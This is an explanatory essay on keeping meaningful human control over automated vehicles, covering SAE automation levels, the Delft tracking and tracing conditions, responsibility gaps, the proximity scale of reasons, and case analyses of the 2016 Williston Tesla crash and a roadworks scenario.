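# Keeping operational control of automated vehicles as their technology changes

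## What operational control over an automated vehicle is, and how it is lost

An automated vehicle is a car, truck or bus in which software does some or all of the driving. Operational control over such a vehicle is the ability to act on its steering, brakes and accelerator while it drives. In an ordinary car, only the driver has that ability. In an automated one, the driver may share it with software or hand it over for part of a trip, and some automated taxis have no driver on board. This arrangement can also change after the vehicle is sold, as manufacturers send out new software, drivers pick up good and bad habits, and governments rewrite the rules. Since 2017, engineers, philosophers and psychologists at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands have worked on frameworks for keeping such vehicles under human control, and the later frameworks deal with change directly.

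### Who is driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the standard vocabulary in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which most people in the industry call J3016. J3016 classifies automation systems by how much of the driving task they perform. The driving task is the continuous work of steering, managing speed, watching the road and responding to what happens there. It doesn't include choosing where to go.

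| Level | SAE's name | What the person in the driver's seat has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Drive, perhaps with warnings or momentary emergency braking |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Drive, with sustained help in either steering or speed |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Supervise at all times while the car steers and controls its speed |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Take over when the system asks |
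| 4 | High Driving Automation | Nothing, as long as the car stays within set conditions |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Nothing, wherever a person could drive |

Most people use "driver assistance" to mean Level 2, although SAE gives that name to Level 1. Mercedes-Benz is bringing a new point-to-point driver-assistance system to selected Californian cities in December 2026, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, meaning hardware and software that perform the whole driving task. Waymo's driverless taxis are the usual example of Level 4. Level 5 remains very hard to achieve, as Božović (2026) explains in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*.

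The main division is between Levels 2 and 3. According to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022), the human is still driving up to Level 2 and must supervise constantly, but is not driving from Level 3 upward. Level 3 is difficult because a person who has stopped driving must start again on request. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the levels. They found a mismatch between what the levels cover and what those groups need, but also concluded that a clearly better taxonomy is hard to devise.

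An SAE level applies to whichever feature is switched on, so the same car can operate at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in the next village. The levels describe the role that designers expect a person to play, whatever the person is actually doing. In SAE's example, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is running "still has the role of driver". An investigator can therefore use the level to establish who was supposed to be in control at the time of a crash, but not whether anyone was.

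Most automation also has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its designers intend it to work. *Automated Vehicles*, a plain-language paper by Calvert, Johnsen and George on the Delft frameworks, gives the example of a model whose sensors work poorly in low light. Its designers can restrict it to driving in sufficient daylight, and legislators can reinforce that limit by banning its use outside it. Both steps are meant to keep people from being hurt, and the car's specification includes that aim as a limit on when it can drive.

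### Pedals, capacity and blame

Calling a driver "in control" can mean that she could press the brake, that she understands what is going on and could press it in time, or that she will be held responsible for a crash. In an ordinary car all three are usually true at once, so the same term has covered them all. In an automated vehicle, one can be true without the others.

*Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024), the central text on the Delft frameworks, defines operational control narrowly as the ability to interact with the vehicle's control actuators. On its reading of accident analyses, a driver can have that ability in an emergency and still lack meaningful control. Sometimes this is because the vehicle has left its operational design domain, and often it is because the driver cannot do what the manufacturer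 and the law expect. Published takeover times range from two to 26 seconds. At 100 kilometres an hour, a driver who needs 26 seconds travels more than 700 metres before taking over, even though the brake pedal works the whole time.

A person needs information as well as time to stay in control. She can have her hands near the wheel and not know enough to use them well. For this reason, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that being "in the loop" does not amount to being in control. They take an extreme example from the debate on weapons, an operator whose whole job is to push a button by reflex when a light goes on. A supervising driver is in a better position than that operator, but she has to watch a machine for long stretches in which nothing happens, which people do badly.

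A driver can still be blamed for something she had no ability to control. Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this position, because the person absorbs the blame much as the front of a car absorbs an impact. The simplest rule for today's cars, that the driver is always responsible, invites this outcome. Calvert and colleagues call the rule one-sided and doubt that it is reasonable to expect someone who is practically a passenger to take the wheel at any moment. A liability rule only determines who pays or is held responsible, and does not help anyone brake sooner.

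People can also influence how a car drives without operating it. An engineer who sets the following distance in a car's software doesn't drive any of the cars that use it, but she has a good deal of influence over how thousands of them behave behind a braking lorry. If control means physically operating the car, she has none. The Delft work starts from the idea that this definition is too narrow.

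### Meaningful human control

The broader notion came from a debate about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) traces official concern to a 2012 directive of the US Department of Defense, which required designs that leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department avoided the word "control" because it thought the word too restrictive. The phrase "meaningful human control" is usually credited to Article 36, a British campaign group. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) cites the group's work from 2013. The 2024 chapter instead dates its origin to 2015, when scientists and entrepreneurs signed an open letter against weapons beyond such control. The earlier date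 looks right, since Article 36 was already using the phrase in its publications in 2014.

The idea is hard to carry over from weapons to cars. People fear that automated weapons will remove humans from the decision, whereas removing the human driver is often the aim of automating a car. Firlej and Taeihagh observe that by 2018 US transport policy no longer assumed that a human driver was necessary. A definition of control that required somebody to steer would exclude most of what the industry is trying to build.

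Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote that diplomats and campaigners had supported the principle of meaningful human control without a theory of what it meant, so designers could not tell what to build. They based their own theory on the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who had asked when a person is responsible for her everyday actions. Fischer and Ravizza's first condition is that whatever produces the decision must respond to reasons. An agoraphobic who sees that a stranger in the street needs help, but still cannot go out, does not meet this condition. The second is that whatever produces the decision must be the person's own, which brainwashing would prevent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of what produces the decision, so each condition becomes a requirement on the machine and the people around it.

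The requirement they call **tracking** is that the system be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. If a woman steps onto a pedestrian crossing, the relevant reason is that nobody should hurt her. A car that stops has done the right thing, but one stop is weak evidence of tracking. The test, which they adapt from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is what the system would have done in different circumstances, for example if she had been pushing a bicycle or the paint on the crossing had worn away. Software can get the right answer from the wrong feature. One image classifier separated wolves from huskies very well, but researchers found that it was relying on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. A car that brakes for painted stripes rather than for the person would have the same defect. Designers do not have to fix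 every such weakness in the software, though. If a vehicle cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists, a road authority can keep it away from them by giving it a separate lane.

**Tracing** requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold her accountable for those effects. The name comes from the way people judge a drunk driver. He is incapable of driving properly at the moment of the crash, but people trace his responsibility back to his earlier decision to drink. With an automated car, responsibility may trace back to someone other than the driver, such as an engineer or an employee in a control centre.

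The same person has to understand the system's limits and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overrate the weapon. Much the same can happen in driving. Engineers know that their lane-keeping software loses faded markings, but they regard watching for this as the driver's job. The driver agrees that it is her job but believes that the software can follow any marking. None of them meets the condition, although they all mean well.

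Tracking and tracing are necessary conditions for meaningful human control, but they do not guarantee good behaviour. The theory's founders acknowledge that a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has the weapon under meaningful human control. The theory also does not specify whose reasons a system should follow when people disagree. For example, a regulator, a passenger in a hurry and a cyclist in the next lane may want different things from the same car.

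### Responsibility gaps

Meaningful human control is meant to avoid responsibility gaps, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes as situations in which no moral agent is responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias first applied the term to machines in 2004, when he wrote about "learning automata". He argued that a person can fairly be blamed for an outcome only if they could have foreseen and controlled it. A machine that keeps learning during use will behave in ways that neither its makers nor its users can predict, so nobody can fairly be blamed for what it does. He concluded that society has to choose between giving up such machines and giving up on human responsibility for them.

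In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) accept Matthias's worry but think he described it too narrowly and too pessimistically. Machine learning is only one source of the problem. Companies and bureaucracies have long caused harms for which no individual was to blame, and a car on the road likewise depends on many parties: a driver, a manufacturer, a firm that supplies digital systems, another that supplies the machine learning, other drivers who provide data, a standards agency and a licensing agency. Any of them might contribute to an avoidable crash and have a good excuse. This is the *culpability gap*, the only one of the four that Matthias described.

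Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add three other gaps. A *moral accountability gap* opens when people can no longer explain to each other why they acted as they did. Their example is a doctor who cannot tell a patient the grounds for a diagnosis that software produced. A driver trying to explain to a passenger why the car swerved is in much the same position. The *public accountability gap* affects officials, who owe citizens an explanation of public decisions but may be unable to give one when a private contractor wrote the software and will not disclose how it works. The *active responsibility gap* exists when the people who design, control or use a system are not sufficiently aware, able or motivated to prevent future harm. One example is an engineer or manager who looks only at technical benefits and sincerely believes that side effects are someone else's responsibility.

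The handbook chapter *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* distinguishes writers who doubt that responsibility gaps exist from those who accept that they exist but see little cause for concern. A crude argument for the second view is that a few unattributable deaths are acceptable if automation saves lives overall. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller made a better one in 2016. They pointed out that bridges and buildings sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and that people accept this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. They argued that intelligent machines could be accepted on similar terms if society reduces the total risk, minimises the risk to each individual, and sets a tolerance for failure "as low as technologically feasible". Accidents for which nobody is to blame would still happen under those conditions, but in their view these would wrong no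 one.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but they object that the comparison with bridges assumes what is in dispute. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, whereas lawyers are arguing about what it means for software whose behaviour emerges from data and from the work of several companies.

That reply seems right, but part of Simpson and Müller's position still stands. It may well be tolerable that nobody is to blame for a particular crash. Their position still requires somebody to set the tolerance and check that the machine continues to meet it, which is active responsibility. A bridge also stays more or less as the inspectors approved it, whereas an automated vehicle's technology can change.

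### When the car changes after sale

A car with updatable software can change after it is sold. Suppose a buyer learns how her new car's motorway assistance works, including its trouble with faded markings. A year later, the manufacturer extends the feature to city streets through a wireless update, so her knowledge now describes the old version. After months without incident, she has also begun to glance at the road less often. The pedals are unchanged, and her operational control in the narrow sense is the same as when she bought the car. But the update may have changed which reasons the car responds to, and it has certainly weakened her claim to understand what the car can do. The division of control was sound at sale but is now doubtful, although nobody decided to change it.

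Matthias worried about behaviour that nobody can predict. The problem here is that the person in the driver's seat does not know what has changed, even though an engineer may know precisely. Rules change too. *Automated driving global code greenlit* (China Daily, 2026) reported that the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems won formal approval in June 2026, long after many of the cars now on the road were designed.

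Change can also improve control. A near-collision may teach a driver to keep a longer distance, and an update can remove a fault from every car of a model. Calvert and colleagues want designers and governments to steer this process. They acknowledge that their first diagram of who influences a vehicle is "a static representation of a dynamic system", so they drew a second one showing the feedback through which control grows.

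The frameworks appeared over about seven years. After Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's 2018 paper, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio devised the proximity scale, published online in 2019 and in print in 2020, which orders people and their reasons by how closely they bear on a vehicle's behaviour. Simeon Calvert, a traffic engineer, and colleagues added a scoring table for the tracing condition in 2019. The Delft project that supported much of this work ended in 2021, and its members published a synthesis in 2022. Calvert then worked with Stig Johnsen, a safety researcher at the Norwegian institute SINTEF, and Ashwin George, a doctoral candidate at Delft, to extend the scale to vehicles and roads (the integrated system proximity framework) and to draw the feedback diagram (operational process design). *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert,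 Johnsen and George, 2023) appeared first as a preprint and then as a handbook chapter in 2024. In 2025 Calvert generalised the scheme to all kinds of autonomous systems, drawing on weapons and surgical robots as well as cars.

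## The proximity scale and whose reasons steer the vehicle

An engineer designing a vehicle to track human reasons has too many to choose from. The driver alone may want to turn right, get home and be in bed by eleven. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, built the proximity scale to order everyone's reasons by how closely each one influences what the vehicle does. They worried that without a framework like this, designers would pick the "relevant" reasons arbitrarily.

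### Michon's three driving tasks

The scale starts from traffic psychology, where the Dutch psychologist John Michon divided driving into three layers in 1985. Strategic tasks, such as choosing a destination and a route, concern the whole journey. Tactical tasks are manoeuvres, such as overtaking or accepting a gap at a junction. Operational tasks are the small actions that make up a manoeuvre, such as turning the wheel or pressing the brake. Each layer constrains the one below it, so a driver's decision to overtake largely determines how she then steers and uses the pedals.

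Michon's model describes tasks, but Mecacci and Santoni de Sio derive a notion of control from it. On this notion, a person controls a vehicle to the extent that it responds to her plans, manoeuvres or operations, and loses control when it responds to none of them. This suits partial automation quite well, since we can say that the car has taken over the lower tasks and left the strategic ones to the driver.

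They think the notion is too weak. A passenger who types an address into a driverless taxi has a plan, and the taxi responds to it, so she would count as being in control even if she had no idea how it was driving and no influence over it. The taxi could then act very differently from how she would have chosen. The notion also applies to software as well as people. A program that turns the wheel has operational control in Michon's sense, but nobody can hold a program responsible for a crash, so an investigator could identify the controller without finding anyone responsible.

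### What the scale borrows from the philosophy of action

For something stronger, they turned to philosophers who study how reasons explain what people do. In her 1957 book *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished three kinds of intention. Someone may open a door intentionally, enter a flat with the intention of stealing, or intend to go to the cinema tonight without yet doing anything about it. These intentions lie at different distances from the action. Anscombe also held that the concept is mainly useful for making sense of behaviour, and that physical explanations better explain its causes.

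The Delft scale takes its vocabulary from Alfred Mele's 1992 summary of Michael Bratman's work on intentions about the future. Mele called intentions for the present *proximal* and intentions for later *distal*. On Bratman's account, distal intentions usually belong to larger plans. They limit what else a person can consistently intend, and they resist reconsideration to some extent. For example, a driver who plans to be in Utrecht by noon does not reconsider that plan at every junction.

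Joseph Raz counted rules and norms as reasons for action because they coordinate more immediate intentions, much as plans do. These reasons are more distant than anyone's personal plans. Donald Davidson used Joel Feinberg's phrase "accordion effect" to describe how a single action has many correct descriptions, some wider than others, as an accordion can be squeezed or pulled out. In Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's example, a car steers right because its driver intends to leave the motorway, because she wants to go home, and because she wants to be rested for work tomorrow.

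The philosophers mostly related a person's reasons to her own actions. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the same structure to relate people's reasons to the behaviour of a whole traffic system, including its drivers, vehicles, roads and laws. This means the reasons that explain a car's movements can belong to someone who has never sat in it.

### What proximity measures

The scale is continuous, and only the relative position of two reasons matters. For convenience one can mark off a few classes:

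| Kind of reason | Example | Nearest task in Michon's model | Who typically holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal intention | Brake now | Operational | Driver |
| Intermediate intention | Overtake this lorry | Tactical | Driver |
| Distal intention or plan | Get home safely | Strategic | Driver or passenger |
| Norm or value | Keep to the speed limit; help crash victims | None | Government, society |

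A reason is more distal the earlier it precedes the action and the more complex it is. The intention to brake comes just before the braking, while the plan to drive home exists earlier. That plan also divides into taking a certain road at a certain speed, and then into braking, steering and accelerating. An intention to brake usually doesn't divide any further. Complex reasons affect the vehicle only through simpler ones, so a speed limit slows a car only if a driver or a program brakes because of it.

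In a car, movement follows a proximal intention almost immediately, but other machines may respond more slowly. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine somebody on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars away from a crater, with a delay of around 14 minutes. Her intention to steer is still the most proximal reason, because the delay adds the same amount of time between her wider plans and the vehicle's response. But she may be unable to avoid the crater. If the vehicle will reach the edge in ten minutes, a command sent now from Earth will arrive too late.

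Time and complexity can also place the same reason at different points on the scale. "Stop at a red light" is a very simple reason, yet it comes from a legislature and is decades older than any driver's plan for the evening. Veluwenkamp observes that the scale has no exact definition, and this example shows why it might need one. The ambiguity is acceptable when sorting reasons roughly, but not in a program that settles conflicts between reasons by their position on the scale.

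People often have distal reasons without proximal ones. A bus passenger, for example, intends to reach the station but has no view on when the driver should brake. Different kinds of people typically hold different kinds of reasons, but a legislator driving home from parliament has reasons at both ends of the scale.

### The 2016 Tesla crash

On 7 May 2016, near Williston in Florida, a Tesla Model S ran under the trailer of a lorry that was turning left across its path. The impact sheared off the roof and killed the driver, who was using Autopilot, a Level 2 driver-assistance system. Earlier discussions of the case at Delft had concentrated on tracing, but Mecacci and Santoni de Sio ask what the car was tracking. The official account, the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), gives enough detail to check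 their answer.

Judged by the driver's proximal reasons, the car performed well. His last input, 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact, raised the cruising speed to 74 miles an hour, and the car was still doing 74 when it hit the trailer more than two miles later. The NTSB calculated that he had up to 10.4 seconds on that road to see the lorry and respond. He had operational control in the narrow sense until the end, because the brakes worked and, as Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out, the car would have stopped if he had braked in time.

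The driver also intended to arrive safely, but the car did not respond to that intention. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give two explanations. The sensors failed to detect the lorry, so the car could not avoid it unaided. Earlier in the trip, the system had also failed to detect that the driver could not step in, so it never took a safer course, such as slowing down and stopping in the emergency lane. They call this a control gap, because the driver had stopped pursuing his general intention himself and the designers had not built a car that would reliably carry it out for him.

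The recorded data complicate their second explanation. As a fallback, Autopilot would slow to a full stop in its lane and switch on the hazard lights if the driver ignored a series of warnings. But engaging with the steering wheel restarted the series. In the 37 minutes that Autopilot was active, the system showed seven visual warnings, went on to a chime after six of them, and detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds. Those touches kept the fallback from starting. Tesla's designers had used force on the wheel to measure attention. The NTSB judged this a poor measure, because driving is a visual task and a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. In the terms of the scale, the designers treated a very proximal input as evidence of a distal intention to supervise.

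A car that recognised the lorry would have served both kinds of reason, but no such car was for sale. None of the companies that US regulators contacted had designed automatic braking for crossing traffic in models up to 2016. Tesla instructed drivers in its manual to use the steering feature only on roads with entry and exit ramps, and neither road on this trip had them. The software could already distinguish between the roads. On the first, which had no central divider, it held the car to 65 miles an hour, 5 over the limit, although the driver had set 70. On the second it would have allowed 90. Tesla could have used the same information to make Autopilot unavailable on both roads, leaving the driver to steer and look after his own safety. Alternatively, a camera could have tracked his head or eyes, as in Cadillac's 2018 system, so that the car slowed and stopped once he had clearly stopped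 watching the road. He could then have travelled without steering for as long as this didn't put his arrival at risk.

The NTSB recommended that manufacturers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to sense a driver's engagement. Tesla had already sent new software to its whole fleet in September 2016. The update shortened the time drivers could keep their hands off the wheel, and after three alerts it made automatic steering unavailable for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. A decision by people far from any of the drivers thus reduced how long a driver could go between touches of the wheel in every Tesla with the system. Drivers could still switch Autopilot on along any road with adequate lane markings.

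Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more human intervention does not always bring more meaningful human control, and that better automation can increase such control if designers make it responsive to the right reasons. The crash partly supports them, but they barely mention the lorry driver. The NTSB's finding of probable cause lists the lorry driver's failure to give way first, then the Tesla driver's inattention, with the design of the automation as a contributing factor. If the system under control includes all the traffic, as they say, tracking failed in the lorry too.

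### When reasons conflict

The Williston driver had set a speed 9 miles an hour over the limit, so his proximal intention conflicted with the law as well as with his own safety. To show how a highly automated car might settle such conflicts, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer a sample algorithm with two rules:

1. Respond to a proximal reason if and only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
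2. Respond to the most proximal reason that the first rule allows.

Suppose a driver asks the car to go 74 where the limit is 65. The speed limit is more distal than her wish, so the first rule excludes the wish and the car goes 65. The second rule then lets the car respond to her other lawful wishes, such as staying in the left lane. The car's designers have put public rules ahead of individual freedom, though the paper acknowledges that a different algorithm could give the user more control.

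Two stories set on the same foggy night illustrate the algorithm. Lucy distrusts the autopilot and drives herself. Near a dark alley, her car cuts the engine and swerves round a wreck she hasn't seen. She intends to go straight on, but she also intends to get home, and the car gives priority to getting home because it is the more distal intention. John comes to the same place with the autopilot on. He knows he ought to stop and help but doesn't feel like it. When he grabs the wheel and accelerates, the car disconnects the steering and pedals, pulls over, places an emergency call and tells him to put on his safety vest. It gives priority to the duty to rescue because that duty is more distal than John's plan for the evening.

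The first rule has a flaw if taken literally. Suppose a driver who is late for a train brakes for a child. Her intention to brake conflicts with her plan to catch the train, and the plan is more distal, so under the rule the car should ignore the brake pedal. This is obviously not the intended result. The algorithm gives the right result only if the car works down from the distal end and discards each reason that conflicts with one it has already accepted. The car then discards the plan because it conflicts with the norm against hitting children, so the plan can no longer block the braking.

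A more distal reason is not necessarily a more important one. Speed limits are both distal and important. A rule against crossing a solid line is just as distal, but if a branch has fallen across the lane and the road is otherwise clear, most people would want the car to cross the line and go round. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) proposes tracking as the basis for guidelines on routine situations whose ethics are unclear. Such guidelines need some measure of how much a reason matters, which the proximity scale does not provide.

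John's car takes away his operational control to follow somebody else's reasons. This is defensible only if the car has interpreted the scene correctly, which the Williston car did not do when it missed a lorry in clear daylight.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio anticipate part of this worry. Recognising reasons and the conflicts between them seems to require an understanding of meaning that machines might not have soon. They answer that the tracking system is the whole arrangement of people, devices and roads, so a human supervisor or a well-designed junction can do some of the recognising. Machines have also improved since 2019. *CARE Drive* (2026) presents a method for testing driving models that process both images and language. Evaluators state human reasons explicitly and check whether a model's decisions respond to them systematically, without needing access to the model's internal workings.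 This makes tracking observable, though somebody still has to choose which reasons to test.

### Who decides which reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who founded the theory, made one such choice for cars. They wrote that an automated vehicle should always be able to comply with all the traffic rules set by the public authority. They added that it should sometimes also follow unwritten conventions that reflect road users' interests, but possibly not an individual driver's idiosyncratic reading of them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio are more reserved. They say they are not campaigning for cars like John's, and that reasonable people and policymakers may disagree on the normative question of which reasons a system should track.

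The proximity scale lists whose reasons could steer the vehicle and shows where those reasons conflict, but it doesn't determine which should prevail. Public bodies don't always make that choice. Tesla's engineers ranked the driver's wishes against the law when they capped the speed on one Florida road and let the driver set any speed up to 90 mph on another.

Herman Veluwenkamp objects that the intentions, plans, norms and values Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place on the scale are not, strictly speaking, reasons. Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons from normative ones. A motivating reason is the consideration on which somebody acts, and on the standard account it consists of a belief and a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. For example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it is not going to rain,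 she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one.

Veluwenkamp argues that tracking has to follow normative reasons, drawing on the theories of responsibility that the Delft account builds on. Those theories deny that a drug addict with irresistible cravings is in control of what she does. Yet she responds to her motivating reasons, since she wants the drug and believes that taking it will satisfy the craving. If that were enough for control, she would be in control. She cannot respond to the normative reason she has to stop. Veluwenkamp therefore keeps the proximity scale but would have designers use it for normative reasons, from proximal to distal, instead of motivating ones.

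This seems right, and it improves on the paper's explanation of its stories. Lucy wanted to drive straight on because she believed the lane was clear, but the wreck in it was a reason for her to swerve whether or not she knew about it. Likewise, the people injured in the crash were a reason for John to stop, however he felt.

The correction creates a problem, because motivating reasons are mental states and always belong to someone, while normative reasons may not. A man may have an agent-relative reason to visit his mother, because she is *his* mother. If the reason is only that the visit would produce some happiness, it is agent-neutral, and anyone who could produce as much would have an equally strong reason. Classical utilitarians hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. If they are right, the reason not to hit a pedestrian belongs equally to the driver, the engineer and the regulator,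 and we can't work out which of them is responsible just from knowing that a car failed to track it. But Mecacci and Santoni de Sio wanted the scale to help identify whose reasons a system follows, and so who is, or could be, in control.

Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. Defenders of the theory can deny that moral reasons are agent-neutral, which has the drawback that many philosophers and ordinary people accept some form of consequentialism. They can return to motivating reasons and give up the support of the theories of responsibility. Or they can use tracing alone to determine who is responsible, and require only that the system respond to the right reasons for tracking. He finds the last option the most plausible.

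Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) offer a reply in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, which concerns software agents. They argue that reasons attach to people through their roles. In their example, the head of a research group delegates her correspondence to an AI agent. Confidentiality may ultimately matter to everyone, but she has a duty to maintain it as a member of her institution, and a duty to mentor as the supervisor of particular students. An agent that tracks these reasons is therefore tracking hers. They acknowledge that this limits the theory to cases where someone holds such a role.

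The reply works for some duties. An engineer has a duty to test the braking software that a passenger does not have, so if the software was not tested, one knows whom to ask. The reply works less well for the reasons that matter most in a crash. The driver, engineer and licensing official all have role-based duties to protect the pedestrian, so if the car hits her, the failure of tracking still implicates all of them. Distinguishing between them requires facts about what each one knew and could have done, and those facts belong to tracing. The reply therefore does not defeat Veluwenkamp's third option on this point.

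### Is responsiveness a kind of control?

A sceptic may accept all this and still doubt that it should be called "control", which ordinarily means that one thing acts on another. Santoni de Sio and colleagues acknowledge that their account is "a control philosophy, not an operational control theory", and that it rests on coordination between a system's behaviour and people's reasons, which is more abstract than the causal relation engineers study. In Nozick's theory of knowledge, someone who knows the score of a tennis match has beliefs that track the score, but we would not say that the players control her.

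Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have a good argument that causation is not sufficient for control. An agoraphobic's own mind keeps her indoors, but she lacks the rational control that responsibility requires. This doesn't show that control is possible without causation. Suppose a legislature sets a limit of 65, and a manufacturer happens to have capped its cars at 65 to save battery power. The cars do what the legislature wants, but only by coincidence. This doesn't count as tracking, which requires that the cars would have kept to 55 if the legislature had chosen that limit instead. For that to happen, something has to carry the new limit to the cars, such as a road sign that the camera reads or an engineer who changes the map. Tracking therefore still requires a causal connection, though it may be a very long one.

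This kind of connection is harder to find if tracking follows normative reasons. A car that brakes for a child is responding to a fact about the road, whether or not any living person wants anything at that moment. Such a car might behave very well with nobody in control. A car that follows motivating reasons is easier for people to direct, but they can direct it badly, as the Williston driver did when he set it to 74. The Delft theory requires a car that responds to what actually matters, and people who can change what it responds to and know they will have to answer for it.

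## The integrated system proximity framework for people, vehicle and road

The proximity scale orders people and their reasons, but things such as software, maps and road signs also control a modern car. In their 2024 chapter, Calvert and colleagues therefore keep the scale for people and add two rows beneath it, one for the vehicle and one for the road infrastructure. They call this the integrated system proximity framework and consider the new rows as important as the first.

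### Three rows

Every row runs from distal to proximal and has two parts. The *reasons* are the aims and limits that should guide behaviour, and the *system control components* are the people or devices that act on those reasons. Cars and roads have no reasons of their own, so the reasons in their rows derive from human ones. For example, a designer who wants to prevent collisions can program a minimum following distance, which then counts as a human reason embedded in the vehicle.

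| Row | Part | Towards the distal end | Towards the proximal end |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Reasons | Values and norms | Plans, then intentions |
| People | Control components | Society; designers and policymakers; law enforcement | Drivers and passengers |
| Vehicle | Reasons | Legislation; operational design domain | What the software optimises, and the limits on it |
| Vehicle | Control components | Driving software (the ADCS); messages sent to the vehicle | Driver assistance; displays and controls |
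| Infrastructure | Reasons | Road design; ratings of how ready a road is for automated driving; physical state of the road | What the digital systems optimise, and the limits on them |
| Infrastructure | Control components | Traffic management centres; data links to vehicles | Signals, signs and road markings |

Some control components work out a response, as driving software does when it plans a path. Others respond in a way their designers fixed in advance, like a traffic signal on a fixed timer. Designers can also embed reasons more or less explicitly. *CARE Drive* describes recent modular driving software for which researchers listed the relevant people and their reasons. The software then chose the path that best served those reasons. An engineer can read and correct such a list, whereas a single large neural network may contain nothing comparable.

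Veluwenkamp objects to calling plans and intentions "reasons", and this objection applies even more to an operational design domain. In the lower two rows, it is safer to read "reasons" as settings that ought to serve somebody's reasons.

Calvert and colleagues draw tracing as an arrow from the people to the other two rows. People control the vehicle and the road by shaping the reasons embedded in them. A policymaker does this at a distance by influencing legislation, while a driver does it directly by steering when the automation cannot handle a situation. The tracking arrows show the system following human reasons, and each component should follow them as closely as possible. In their plain-language paper, they use dotted lines for the infrastructure row because its connections are often less direct. For example, good lane markings help a car stay where it is safe to drive only if its software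 uses them.

The tracing arrow can mislead because it shows influence but not understanding. A legislator may change how thousands of cars behave without knowing what their sensors can detect, so an arrow from her to a car doesn't show that she meets the tracing condition.

In the original row for people, the framework also renames "human agents" as "system control components", because a traffic signal is not an agent and the same label is meant to cover all three rows. The drawback is that the shared label hides a difference in responsibility. A driver and a signal can both control a car, but only the driver can be held responsible for doing so. Any search for a responsible person therefore has to end in the top row.

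The other change is to name designers and policymakers explicitly. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci had already shown why these people matter by applying the original scale to a crash in Arizona, in which an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian. The legal process focused on the operator on board, who could have intervened but did not. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also considered Uber, which had chosen to test features on public roads before they were safe, and the Arizona authorities, who had allowed the tests in order to attract technology companies. In their view, both bear some moral culpability at first sight and owe the victim's relatives and the public an explanation.

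Calvert and colleagues suggest that governments fill in the framework together with manufacturers, drivers' organisations and other groups. They would begin with the people and their reasons, do the same for the vehicles and roads, and then draw the lines of tracking and tracing. This could expose reasons that nobody has made explicit, reasons that are explicit but missing from the law and the operational design domain, and reasons that are in the law but not yet in any system that controls a car.

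### A lane closed for roadworks

Suppose a road authority closes one lane of a motorway overnight so a crew can resurface it. In the row for people, the most distal reason is that nobody should hurt the crew. Policymakers have turned this into a lower speed limit and a duty to obey lane-closure signs. A driver approaching the works plans to reach the airport and intends to stay in her lane as long as she can.

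In the infrastructure row, engineers have decided where the closure begins and how gradually the lane narrows. The traffic management centre shows a red cross above the lane and sends a digital message to vehicles that can receive it. At the proximal end, the crew puts out cones and lays yellow lines over the white ones.

If the car's operational design domain excludes roadworks, the system should return the driving task to the driver, or stop somewhere safe, before it reaches them. If the domain includes roadworks, the software has to find a gap and change lanes within the speed and distance limits its designers set. If the car has only driver assistance, the driver is supposed to be supervising already, and a display may prompt her to steer.

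A test of tracking is whether the car would change lanes half a kilometre earlier if the crew had started the closure half a kilometre earlier. It would if it responds to the cones or to an accurate message, but it might not if it relies on a map made the day before.

Now suppose the old white lines are still visible under the yellow ones, and the software follows the white. The crew has marked the road well enough for human drivers, and the software is doing what it does on every other road. Each looks acceptable on its own, but the combination steers the car towards the crew. The larger framework treats this fault as a mismatch between the vehicle and infrastructure rows, while a diagram that contains only people has no obvious place for it.

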